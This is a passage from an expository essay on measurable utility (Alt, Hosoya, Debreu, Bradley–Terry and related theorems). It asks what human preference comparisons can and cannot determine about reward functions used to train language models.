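Under the first set of scores, the biscuit adds 4 with tea and 1 without, so the two goods go well together. Under the third set, it adds 2 with tea and 3 without. We cannot tell which set is right from the ranking of the four bundles, but we can from a single comparison of C → D with A → B.

Suppose the person ranks the six changes in the order of the first column, from A → B as the smallest gain to A → D as the largest. This ranking rules out the third set of scores and illustrates condition 5. Since A → B is a smaller gain than B → C, and B → C is a smaller gain than C → D, the combined change A → C must be a smaller gain than B → D. If the person judged otherwise, no scores could represent their judgments.

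The second set of scores, however, ranks the six changes in the same order as the first, and no choice of zero and unit turns one set into the other. If both sets are rescaled so that A gets 0 and D gets 1, C gets 3/7 (about 0.43) in the first and 0.3 in the second. Comparisons among four bundles therefore do not fully determine the scores. Alt's proof determines them by also using the bundles in between, such as half a cup of tea with a third of a biscuit.

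### From halfway points to numbers

The proof begins with any two bundles x₀ ≺ x₁ and assigns them the values 0 and 1. The next step requires a bundle z halfway between them, meaning that (x₀ → z) ∼ (z → x₁).

To find a halfway bundle, Alt considers two sets. The first contains every z for which moving from x₀ to z brings at most as much gain as moving from z to x₁, written (x₀ → z) ≼ (z → x₁). The second contains every z for which the first move brings at least as much gain as the second. Both sets are closed by condition 6, and every bundle belongs to at least one of them by condition 2. Neither is empty, because x₀ belongs to the first and x₁ to the second. The space of bundles is connected, so two non-empty closed sets that cover it must share a point, and any shared point is a halfway bundle.

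This bundle gets the value 1/2. The bundles halfway between it and each end get 1/4 and 3/4, and so on through all the dyadic fractions, those whose denominator is a power of two. Beyond x₁, a bundle x₂ such that (x₁ → x₂) ∼ (x₀ → x₁) gets the value 2, if one exists. If no bundle is that good, the next value to try is 3/2, then 5/4, and so on. The scale extends below x₀ in the same way.

Condition 5 ensures that the steps on this scale are equal wherever they lie. Suppose the half-step from 1 to 3/2 were a greater gain than the half-step from 0 to 1/2. The two halves of each step are equal, so the half-step from 3/2 to 2 would also be a greater gain than the one from 1/2 to 1. Adding the halves would make the step from 1 to 2 greater than the step from 0 to 1, but x₂ was chosen to make them equal.

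For every other bundle x, f(x) is the only real number that separates the values of the dyadic bundles worse than x from the values of those better than x. With A at 0 and D at 1, both sets of scores put the cup of tea, C, between the 1/4 bundle and the 1/2 bundle. One set puts it at 3/7, above the 3/8 bundle, and the other puts it at 0.3, below that bundle. Asking the person to compare the tea with the 3/8 bundle therefore rules out one of the two sets. If 3/7 is right, further questions place the tea between 3/8 and 7/16, then between 27/64 and 55/128, and so on towards 3/7.

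Condition 7 keeps the values finite, because a chain of equal steps reaches every bundle. It also ensures that whenever x ≻ y, some dyadic bundle lies strictly between them, so x gets a higher value than y. Alt then proves that f is continuous. Comparing two changes between dyadic bundles amounts to counting equal steps, and continuity extends the result to all bundles.

Alt's theorem (1936) is that conditions 1 to 7 hold if and only if there is a continuous function f such that, for all bundles,

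x ≽ y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y), and

(x → y) ≽ (z → u) exactly when f(y) − f(x) ≥ f(u) − f(z).

Any other function g with these two properties has the form g(x) = a·f(x) + b, where a is positive. To see why, let g(x₀) = b and g(x₁) = b + a. The gain from x₀ to the halfway bundle equals the gain from there to x₁, so g must assign the halfway bundle b + a/2. The same reasoning gives b + a·r for the dyadic bundle with value r, and Alt extends the formula to all other bundles by proving that g must be continuous. So f is a difference representation.

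Conversely, if a function like f exists, most of the conditions follow almost immediately. For instance, we get condition 5 by adding inequalities. Condition 7 needs a longer argument, because the numbers that continue the chain must be the values of actual bundles. This holds because a continuous function on a connected space takes every value between any two of its values.

### What goes wrong without connectedness

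With only three alternatives, scored 0, 1 and 2.5, a difference representation exists by construction, but condition 7 fails. The chain from 0 to 1 would need a next alternative at 2, but there is none, and the remaining gain of 1.5 is more than one step. There is also no alternative halfway between the first two.

Uniqueness can also fail, as it did for the tea and biscuit scores. Basu (1982) found in *Determinateness of the Utility Function* that comparisons of utility differences fix the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit if the utility functions are continuous and the alternatives form a connected space. Without these conditions, the claim, which dates from the 1930s, is not true in general.

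When the alternatives come in separate pieces, comparisons of changes can fix the scale within each piece but leave the distance between the pieces partly open, even if there are infinitely many alternatives. For example, suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, and each number is its own score. Adding 10 to every score in the upper piece does not change gains within a piece, which never exceed 1. Gains from the lower piece to the upper one shift from between 9 and 11 to between 19 and 21, and their order stays the same. The old and new score functions are both continuous and rank all changes identically, but they differ in how much higher they score the upper piece. The same could happen to a reward function if the embeddings of actual texts fall into separate clusters.

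### Three axioms instead of seven

Alt's result had little influence for decades. In a 1955 paper, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet wrote that no adequate axiomatization of utility differences existed, and gave eleven axioms of their own. Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, follows Moscati in suggesting that they did not know Alt's article, which had appeared in German. In 1975 Lloyd Shapley reduced the axioms to three, but only for alternatives that form an interval of the number line.

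Yuhki Hosoya's *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* extends Shapley's result to alternatives in any separable, path-connected Hausdorff space. Hausdorff means that any two distinct points lie in open sets that do not overlap. The judge provides only a complete and transitive ranking of changes. This also gives a ranking of alternatives, in which x ≽ y means that the change y → x is at least as great a gain as staying at y. The axioms, in Alt's arrow notation, are as follows.

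- Consistency: x ≽ y exactly when (z → x) ≽ (z → y), for all x, y and z.
- Crossover: (a → b) ∼ (c → d) exactly when (a → c) ∼ (b → d).
- Continuity: the set of all quadruples (a, b, c, d) with (a → b) ≽ (c → d) is closed.

In the tea and biscuit example, crossover means that if a biscuit adds as much to tea as it adds to nothing, then tea adds as much to a biscuit as it adds to nothing. Both statements are equivalent to the scores of A and D having the same sum as those of B and C.

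Hosoya (2021) proved that a continuous difference representation exists exactly when these three axioms hold, and that this representation is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. A lemma in Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) strengthens the uniqueness result. If a connected Hausdorff space has a continuous difference representation, every other difference representation, continuous or not, differs from it only in zero and unit.

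Several of Alt's conditions follow from the axioms. One is the chain condition, whose proof uses separability through Debreu's ordinal theorem. Suppose instead that an endless chain a₀, a₁, a₂, … of equal improvements never gets past some alternative z. The theorem gives a continuous utility v, and the values v(a₀), v(a₁), … rise towards a limit. Because the space is connected, some alternative z* has that limit as its value. Let w be halfway between a₀ and z*. Since w is worse than z*, some aₖ is better than w, so k steps cover more than half the way from a₀ to z*. Another k steps then lead past z*, which is impossible because every member of the chain is at most as good as z*.

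Most of the proof needs only connectedness. Path-connectedness is used at the end, to extend the result from alternatives with dyadic values to all the others, a step that Alt treated as immediate. The continuity axiom requires the alternatives themselves to converge in the space, not just their values. Hosoya therefore takes an alternative x that is not the best, joins it by a path to a better one, and considers the last point on the path that is no better than x. This point ties with x. Just beyond it, the path contains alternatives with dyadic values arbitrarily close to the point, so a sequence of them converges to it in the space and continuity applies.

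Hosoya left open whether the theorem holds on every connected separable space. A 1988 theorem by Peter Wakker requires only connectedness, but it assumes Alt's condition 5 outright, along with a version of crossover for inequalities. Caldini states the theorem for connected separable spaces with Shapley's three axioms. The proof merges tied alternatives and uses the ranking to define which alternatives are close. When closeness is defined this way, a connected separable space is a copy of an interval, so it is path-connected anyway. If closeness is defined another way, as it is for embeddings, the proof must also show that continuity is preserved when tied alternatives are merged, which Caldini calls routine but does not prove.

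The missing argument shows that connectedness is enough. Suppose f(b) − f(a) ≥ f(d) − f(c), where f is the function built from the dyadic values. We have to show that (a → b) ≽ (c → d). We replace b and c with slightly better alternatives b′ and c′ that have dyadic values, and a and d with slightly worse ones, a′ and d′. The inequality is now strict, and f already ranks changes between dyadic alternatives correctly, so (a′ → b′) ≽ (c′ → d′).

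Now keep a′, c′ and d′ fixed, and consider the set of all alternatives that could take the place of b′ without upsetting this comparison. The set is closed by continuity. It contains everything better than b, and if it contained anything no better than b, it would contain b as well. If b were missing, the set would therefore consist of exactly the alternatives better than b. These also form an open set, so the space would split in two, which a connected space cannot do. Hence b belongs to the set, and we can put b back in place of b′. The same reasoning restores a, c and d one at a time. (If one of the four is a best or worst alternative, the replacement has to go the other way, but the strict inequality leaves room for that.)

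The distinction doesn't matter for the space of all embedding vectors, because a straight line joins any two of its points. It would matter for a set of embeddings that is connected but not path-connected. Neither version of the theorem applies to a set in separate pieces.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Averaging the scores from a perfect difference representation may not rank gambles correctly. Suppose nothing scores 0, tea scores 3, and tea with a biscuit scores 7. A coin toss between nothing and tea with a biscuit averages 3.5, which is more than the 3 for tea, but a cautious person may still prefer the certain tea. This preference violates none of Alt's conditions, which don't involve probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function, which ranks gambles by their average utility, would have to give this person a higher score for tea, such as 4.

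Hosoya examines a case in which the two functions must agree. John Harsanyi, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind of utility, and Charles Harvey, using Alt's, each gave axioms under which a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If both sets of axioms hold, along with some conditions on the society, each member's two utility functions are the same up to the choice of zero and unit. Hosoya finds this paradoxical, since nothing in either set seems to connect attitudes to risk with strength of preference, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. This means that measuring strength of preference accurately would not by itself justify maximising an average, as reinforcement learning does.

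### Can anyone observe a comparison of changes?

Alt's article reduces the question of whether utility is measurable to simpler questions, and Alt said at the outset that it would not settle the original one. The first condition has a clear empirical basis, because people reveal how they rank bundles when they exchange one for another. For the second, Alt admitted that the central question of whether we can learn from experience at all how a person compares two changes was still open, but had "well-founded hope" of a positive answer before long.

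The hope was premature. Suppes later tried to keep utility differences while tying them to choices, and Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility*, see both promise and limits in the attempt. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, disputes the common view that utility differences are meaningless without separate data comparing changes. Some comparisons follow from a ranking alone. In the table above, A → D is the largest gain in every column, and would be for any scores that rank the four bundles correctly. But the ranking doesn't determine how C → D compares with A → B, which settles whether tea and biscuits complement each other.

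Standard preference data for reward models contain no comparisons of changes, since each record concerns one pair of responses. The graded scales that some annotators use allow rough comparisons. For example, a judge might call one response "much better" than its rival and another only "slightly better" than its rival. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected allow finer comparisons. If an annotator would pay more for one improvement than for another, we can read this as an instance of condition 2 and then test conditions 4 and 5 on the answers. Such a test would still rely on what people say they would pay. In 1958, Debreu instead inferred the strength of a preference from how often a person chooses one alternative over the other.

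## From choice frequencies to reward differences

Choice frequencies can supply the comparisons of changes that Alt's conditions require. If a judge picks A over B nine times in ten but C over D only six times in ten, we can treat the preference for A over B as the stronger one. Psychologists have built scales of sensation this way since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, cite the field's adage that "equally often noticed differences are equal" unless people always or never notice them.

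Let P(A, B) be the probability that a judge who must choose between A and B chooses A. Then P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1, and P(A, A) is 1/2 by convention.

### Debreu's 1958 theorem

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Debreu gave two conditions under which the gaps of a single function rank all choice probabilities. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states them for an arbitrary set of alternatives:

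- Quadruple condition: P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).
- Solvability: if P(A, B) ≥ π ≥ P(A, C) for some π strictly between 0 and 1, then some alternative E has P(A, E) = π.

If both hold for all alternatives, there is a function r such that

P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D).

Davidson and Marschak describe an early version of the theorem with one extra condition. They add that only the zero point and unit of r can be chosen freely.

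The quadruple condition is necessary because r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D) can be rearranged as r(A) − r(C) ≥ r(B) − r(D). Suppose a judge picks A over B 60% of the time and C over D 70% of the time. Then r(C) − r(D) must be larger than r(A) − r(B). If the same judge picks A over C 80% of the time and B over D 75% of the time, the rearranged inequality implies the opposite, so no function r fits all four frequencies.

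Solvability requires a set of alternatives rich enough to include one for every intermediate choice probability, but it is not necessary for a reward function to exist. In Ryan's counterexample, the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the larger number *a* over the smaller number *b* with probability 3/4 + (*a* − *b*)/4. No pair has a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, so solvability fails, but differences in r(a) = a still rank all the probabilities correctly.

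Setting D equal to C in the quadruple condition gives the simpler condition that P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, C). Ryan (2019) points out in *Stochastic EU* that win rates against any one fixed alternative are then an ordinal representation. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which scores chatbots by their win rate against GPT-4, rely on this to rank chatbots as direct contests would. The condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each more than half the time, then A beats C at a higher rate than either of those two rates. If one of the two is an even match, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the two rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

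### Derivation: a continuous reward and an increasing link

Debreu's two conditions do not mention which alternatives are close to each other, so they do not make r continuous. We can derive a continuous version from Hosoya's theorem on comparisons of changes. Count the change from B to A as at least as great as the change from D to C when P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D). This ranking of changes is complete and transitive because probabilities are numbers. Hosoya's three axioms then become conditions on choice probabilities:

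- Consistency: P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, C).
- Crossover: P(A, B) = P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) = P(B, D).
- Continuity: if P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) holds along a sequence of quadruples that converges, it holds for the limit too.

The quadruple condition implies consistency, as we have just seen, and applying it in both directions gives crossover. The continuity condition holds whenever P varies continuously with the two alternatives. So if P is continuous and satisfies the quadruple condition on a separable, path-connected Hausdorff space, such as the space of all embedding vectors, then by Hosoya's theorem there is a continuous r whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities.

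The link function follows from r. For every gap t that occurs between two alternatives, let F(t) be the choice probability of any pair with that gap. Pairs with equal gaps have equal probabilities, so it does not matter which pair we use. A larger gap means a larger probability, so F is strictly increasing, and P(A, B) + P(B, A) = 1 gives F(−t) = 1 − F(t). The space is connected and both r and P are continuous, so the gaps fill an interval and so do the probabilities, which makes the increasing function F continuous. The result is

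P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)).

Ryan's judge, who notices even the slightest difference three times in four, also satisfies Hosoya's axioms. The reward r(a) = a is continuous, but P is not, and F jumps from 1/2 to 3/4 as soon as the reward difference exceeds zero. A continuous reward therefore does not guarantee a continuous link.

Changing the unit of r only stretches F horizontally, and stretching cannot turn a logistic curve into a normal one. Complete and exact choice probabilities over a continuum of alternatives would therefore determine the shape of the link. A developer who assumes the logistic link is making a claim about judges that could be false.

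### What Bradley–Terry adds

Under the logistic link, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice, ln[P(A, B)/P(B, A)]. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so log-odds must add along every chain. R. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that, if no probability is 0 or 1, the model is equivalent to a product rule:

P(A, B) · P(B, C) · P(C, A) = P(A, C) · P(C, B) · P(B, A).

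He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, interpret the rule as saying that preference cycles in the two directions are equally probable.

Suppose that P(A, B) = P(B, C) = 0.7, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each comparison. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, giving odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 0.845. With a normal link, which uses the cumulative normal distribution, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.524 standard deviations. The difference between A and C is twice that, or 1.049, which gives a probability of 0.853.

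| P(A, C), given P(A, B) = P(B, C) = 0.7 | Increasing links that fit |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | None |
| 0.75 | Some, but neither logistic nor normal |
| 0.845 | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) |
| 0.853 | Normal |
| 0.90 | Linear |

Suppose P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.70 and P(A, C) is 0.60. The majority choices are transitive, and any scores that put A above B and B above C represent the ranking. But the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Since each of those produces a frequency of 70%, any increasing link from reward differences to choice frequencies would make P(A, C) greater than 0.70. No reward function can therefore produce these frequencies from reward differences alone.

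Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that some link fits the choice frequencies for three alternatives, but with four there may be no such link even if every triple satisfies it. For example, if we add P(B, C) = 0.65 and P(A, D) = 0.90 to the earlier percentages for A, B, C and D, strong transitivity holds for every triple, but the quadruple condition does not hold.

The choice between the logistic and the normal link matters little for moderate preferences. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 8,000 judgments of A against C to separate the logistic prediction of 0.845 from the normal prediction of 0.853 by two standard errors. The links differ more for lopsided choices. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, C beats A about 12 times in 1,000 under the logistic link and about 5 times in 1,000 under the normal link.

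### Frequent choices that are not strong preferences

A judge can consistently choose one option over another even when the two are almost equally good. Davidson and Marschak observe that people always take six cents over five cents, and always take a large sum over nothing. If equal choice frequencies implied equal differences in utility, these two differences would be equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They suggest restricting the theory to probabilities other than 0 and 1, but do not work out the modified axioms. Leaving such comparisons out of an experiment would not be enough, because the theory applies to the whole set of alternatives. The restriction also does not address choices that are nearly certain, such as the preference for a corrected spelling error in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

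Choice frequencies can also stop rising as preferences get stronger. In another of Ryan's examples, no alternative wins more than 75% of the time. The judge picks A over B 60% of the time, but picks each of them over a much worse C exactly 75% of the time. Annotators who sometimes click at random would produce a ceiling like this, and frequencies at the ceiling can't be used to compare the sizes of reward differences.

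A more general difficulty is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Leonard Savage imagined a child who can hardly decide between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't make that choice easy, but the child immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one. Suppose the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony 52% of the time, and the pony over the plain bicycle 52% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that the child will pick the bicycle with the bell over the plain one only 54% of the time, but the child almost always picks it.

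Experiments show the same pattern. In a 1969 study by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but Bradley–Terry would give a difference 2.4 times as large for the similar shapes. This is unusually clear evidence against inferring the size of a difference from choice frequencies, because the true differences are known.

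In a 2012 study, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer had 21 students choose between lotteries, two of which they had adjusted to be equally attractive to each student. The students chose a third lottery over one of these 95% of the time, because it offered both a better prize and a better chance of winning. They chose it over the other only 78% of the time, because that comparison involved a trade-off between prize and probability.

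He and Natenzon study a model that allows for such differences:

P(A, B) = F([u(A) − u(B)] / d(A, B)).

Here d measures how different the two alternatives are and behaves like a distance, so d(A, C) cannot exceed d(A, B) + d(B, C). The larger the distance, the closer the choice probabilities are to one half. He and Natenzon prove that, on a finite set, the model fits the probabilities if and only if they are moderately transitive. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C more often than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three rates are equal. The rectangles and lotteries satisfy this condition. The example with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.60 violates it, so the model cannot explain those numbers, even though it lets noise differ by pair.

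With this flexibility, we can no longer infer the size of the utility gaps from choice frequencies. We can still infer the ranking, since A has higher utility than B exactly when A is chosen more than half the time, and we learn something about which pairs contain more similar options. If we fitted a reward model with a single link to all pairs, differences in comparability would appear as differences in quality.

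### Possible remedies

Ryan acknowledges that models with a single link cannot explain why people rarely pick an option that is obviously worse in every respect. One remedy is to scale the utility gap. Pavlo Blavatskyy's model for uncertain prospects divides the gap by the largest one that could be made from the same outcomes, which is the gap between a prospect that gives the better outcome in every state of the world and one that gives the worse outcome in every state. When one option is better in every state, the ratio is 1, its maximum, whether the advantage is large or small. This explains why people almost always choose the better option, but it also means that the frequency of these choices does not measure the strength of the preference.

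Response times also provide information about the utility gap, since people tend to decide faster when it is large. According to *Time will tell* (2018), if choices depend only on utility gaps, we can predict the exact probability of choosing A over B from the frequencies and response times for A against C and B against C, without assuming a particular link. Frequencies alone would give only the ranking of A and B. But this result assumes that noise does not differ by pair, which is not true of the rectangles.

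Beliefs can also influence choices. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a judge who watches short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. If we ignore this belief, we could conclude that the judge values the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy add a separate term for the reward the judge expects after the clip ends, and prove that under their axioms the reward can be recovered even if the expectation is wrong.

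Baccelli and Mongin raise a more basic objection in *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility*. Debreu's conditions concern only choice probabilities, not strength of preference, so the theorem does not justify interpreting r as a measure of it. Economists also developed models of random choice for people who have no stable ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one, and it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ranking of preference differences. If the quadruple condition holds, r still summarises how reliably a judge picks one alternative over another, but whether it also measures how much the judge cares is a separate empirical question.

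### What averaging the reward requires

For a given prompt, the chatbot whose average reward reinforcement learning maximises is a lottery, a finite list of responses with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in Hosoya's version, has three axioms for preferences over lotteries:

- Order: the preferences are complete and transitive.
- Independence: if lottery p is better than lottery q, then p mixed with any third lottery s is better than q mixed with s in the same proportion, as long as s does not take up the whole mixture.
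- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than s, the proportions at which a mixture of p and s is at least as good as q form a closed set, and so do those at which it is at most as good.

These axioms hold exactly when there is a function u on responses whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the judge does. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, so with three responses we can set u(A) = 1 for the best and u(C) = 0 for the worst. If the judge finds B and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C equally good, then u(B) = 0.8.

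Nothing in this procedure asks how much better A is than B. It is tempting to read the answer from the differences in u, but u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) is only a rearrangement of

½u(A) + ½u(D) ≥ ½u(B) + ½u(C),

which describes a preference between two coin tosses. Baccelli and Mongin, following an argument by Luce and Howard Raiffa from 1957, conclude that such differences reflect attitudes to risk. Interpreting them as strengths of preference would take further axioms.

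Choice frequencies also do not determine which scale to average. Bradley–Terry can be written with a positive strength v = exp(r) for each response, so that P(A, B) = v(A)/[v(A) + v(B)], and the choice probabilities stay the same. With the earlier scores of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, a chatbot that always gives B has a higher average r than one that tosses a coin between A and C (2 versus 1.5), but a lower average v (7.4 versus 10.5).

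Ryan gives conditions under which differences in a single function rank choice frequencies and its averages rank lotteries. The conditions apply to choices between lotteries, and the main one is strong independence. Suppose a judge picks A over B at least as often as C over D. If each of the four is replaced with a coin toss between it and some response E, the judge must still pick the toss with A over the toss with B at least as often as the toss with C over the toss with D. The same must hold for every other mixing proportion. The other conditions are strong stochastic transitivity and a version of solvability for mixtures. To test strong independence, annotators would have to compare lotteries over responses.

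Evidence from ordinary gambles is mixed on whether noise explains violations of independence. Ryan describes a 2007 study by Schmidt and Neugebauer, who gave 24 people the same 28 choices on three consecutive days. Most violations came from people who changed their answers between days, which suggests that noise caused many of them, rather than a settled dislike of averaging. Other experiments suggest the opposite.

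### When strength of preference and expected utility coincide

Hosoya's 2023 theorem, in which Harsanyi's and Harvey's axioms together force each person's two utilities to agree, rests on the following conditions. The alternatives, called states, form a connected Hausdorff space, and society and all its members have continuous utilities of both kinds. The remaining conditions are:

- Pareto: if every member finds one state at least as good as another, and some member finds it better, society ranks it higher.
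- Lotteries: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.
- Changes: if every member finds two changes equally great, so does society.
- Semi-separability: if we pick a state for each member separately, there is a single state that every member finds exactly as good as the one picked for that member.

The condition on lotteries makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, and the condition on changes does the same for difference utilities. Both sums must rank the states the same way. Suppose society is indifferent between raising Ann from 0 to 1 on her difference scale and raising Bob from 0 to 1 on his. Because society adds up difference utilities, it must also be indifferent between raising Ann from 1 to 2 and raising Bob from 0 to 1. The sum of expected utilities must give the same ranking, so Ann's expected utility must rise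 by the same amount in both of her steps. Repeating the argument with smaller steps shows that one of Ann's utilities is a straight-line function of the other.

Semi-separability provides the states that this argument needs. The condition is natural in an economy where each person consumes different goods, and Hosoya notes that side payments can make it hold even for public goods. But annotators judge the same response, and if two of them have similar tastes, no response will be excellent for one and terrible for the other. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the two utilities to coincide in preference data.

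### Why verdicts cannot identify the best chatbot

Whitfill and Slocum extend the problem from one prompt to many. They apply the axioms for expected utility to preferences over whole language models and obtain a reward function that ranks models by their average reward on each prompt, summed over prompts. Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't change the ranking, but all prompts must share one unit of reward, because the developer may have to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another.

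The impossibility theorem uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical no matter how much they collect, so any training algorithm that uses only these data must select the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

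The proof assumes that the data record only which response is better. Choice frequencies could in principle distinguish the two developers, and Bradley–Terry uses them to measure reward differences in a common unit, the amount of noise in the choices. This works only if judges are equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose 70% of judges notice a dangerous medical error and 95% notice an awkward sentence. Bradley–Terry then assigns a reward difference of 0.85 to correcting the error and 2.9 to improving the sentence.

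Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their annotators' payment offers contradict Bradley–Terry, because the distribution of offers is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This inference is weak because the model describes how judgments of a single pair vary. The offers come from thousands of pairs, so their distribution also depends on how the true gaps vary between pairs.

Their experiments are more informative. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that fits the payments instead. In one experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the payment version favoured the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the payment version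 was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

In a simulation, training on the size of each reward gap produced a 50% higher average reward than training on its sign alone, as DPO does. The simulated gaps were exact, which human payments are not. With the payment data, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for gap size and 51.1% for DPO. When each pair was weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on questions of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. The payment data therefore mainly changed which comparisons the chatbot got right, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether stated payments measure importance better than choice frequencies do.

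## What continuity means for text, embeddings and finite data

The theorems that guarantee a continuous reward assume that we know which alternatives are close to each other, and texts have no obvious measure of closeness. For example, "Take 5 mg" differs by only one character from "Take 50 mg" but gives the same advice as "The dose is five milligrams".

Every complete and transitive ranking of texts has a reward function, even without such a measure. A text is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all texts, shorter ones first, and score them by the earlier methods for countable sets. *Construction of Numerical Functions*, a textbook chapter on measurement, credits the underlying theorem to Cantor (1895).

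Continuity places no further restriction on preferences over texts if the distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other. Any two different texts are then at least 1 apart, so no text is the limit of other texts. Every set of texts is therefore closed, and every function on texts is continuous. For example, an annotator who accepts replies of up to 100 words and rejects all longer ones has a continuous preference.

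### Closeness comes from the embedding

Continuity becomes a restriction when the reward is a function of the embedding. Two responses are then close if the network gives them similar vectors, and a continuous reward must give them similar scores. So whether a judge's preference is continuous depends on the network as well as the judge.

If two texts had the same embedding, any function of the embedding would give them the same value. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that if the parameters of the usual kind of language model are drawn from a probability distribution with a density, then with probability 1 all distinct inputs produce distinct vectors at their last token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem for models with a finite context window and notes that real models compute with finite precision,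 which the theorem doesn't cover. Rounding could therefore still make two vectors equal. A reward model that truncates long inputs also gives the same vector to any two responses that differ only after the cutoff.

Different texts can also have embeddings that are close but not identical. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* lists, among its closest pairs, texts that differ only in trailing line breaks. Two such pairs were 1.146 and 1.274 apart, which is small compared with typical distances in those models but far from zero.

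The embeddings of texts are separate points, whereas the motions of a robot can form a continuum. Suppose a clip is a list of 600 numbers, recording the angles of six joints at 100 moments, and each joint can take any angle within its limits. We can turn one clip into another by moving each number steadily to its new value, and every list along the way is also a possible clip. The space of clips is therefore path-connected and second-countable, so the theorems of Debreu and Hosoya both apply. Closeness also has a physical meaning, since nearby clips show similar motions. Obstacles can still break the space into disconnected pieces. If a wheeled robot must drive from one fixed point to another past a pillar, we cannot gradually change a route on the left into a route on the right without passing through routes that hit the pillar.

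### What a finite set of verdicts can refute

Suppose an annotator makes finitely many strict judgments of the form "A is better than B". We draw one point for each embedding, so that responses with the same embedding share a point, and an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner. A continuous reward function on the whole embedding space can fit all the judgments if and only if the arrows form no cycle.

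One direction is immediate, because no reward function can represent a cycle.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. We score each point by the number of arrows in the longest path that ends there. If A beats B, the arrow from B to A extends every path that ends at B, so A scores at least 1 more than B. To turn the scores into a continuous function, let δ be the smallest distance between any two points. Over each point we place a cone whose height is the point's score and which falls to 0 at distance δ/2. The cones do not overlap, so their sum is continuous and equals the score at each point.

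Merging responses with the same embedding can create a preference cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and D beats A, the four responses can be ranked D, A, B, C. But if C and D have the same embedding, a reward computed from the embedding would have to satisfy r(D) > r(A) > r(B) > r(C) = r(D), which is impossible.

When an annotator has compared every pair of responses, checking triples is enough to detect any cycle, because the responses in a longer cycle always include three that form a cycle themselves. When many pairs are missing, the shortest cycle can be long. Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt and one verdict between them. Each response then appears in only one comparison, so unless embeddings coincide, such a dataset cannot contain a cycle, however intransitive the annotator is. Testing transitivity requires at least three responses to the same prompt.

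A linear last layer can fit fewer sets of preferences than an arbitrary continuous function. Suppose the embedding is a single number and an annotator prefers the response at 1 to those at 0 and 2. These preferences contain no cycle, but no linear function is higher at 1 than at both 0 and 2. In general, take the winner's embedding minus the loser's for each verdict. Some linear reward fits all the verdicts if and only if no combination of these differences, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, the differences are 1 and −1, which add up to zero. A cycle is a special case, because the differences around it always add up to zero. This restriction matters less in high dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear function plus a constant can take any chosen values at up to 4,097 points in general position.

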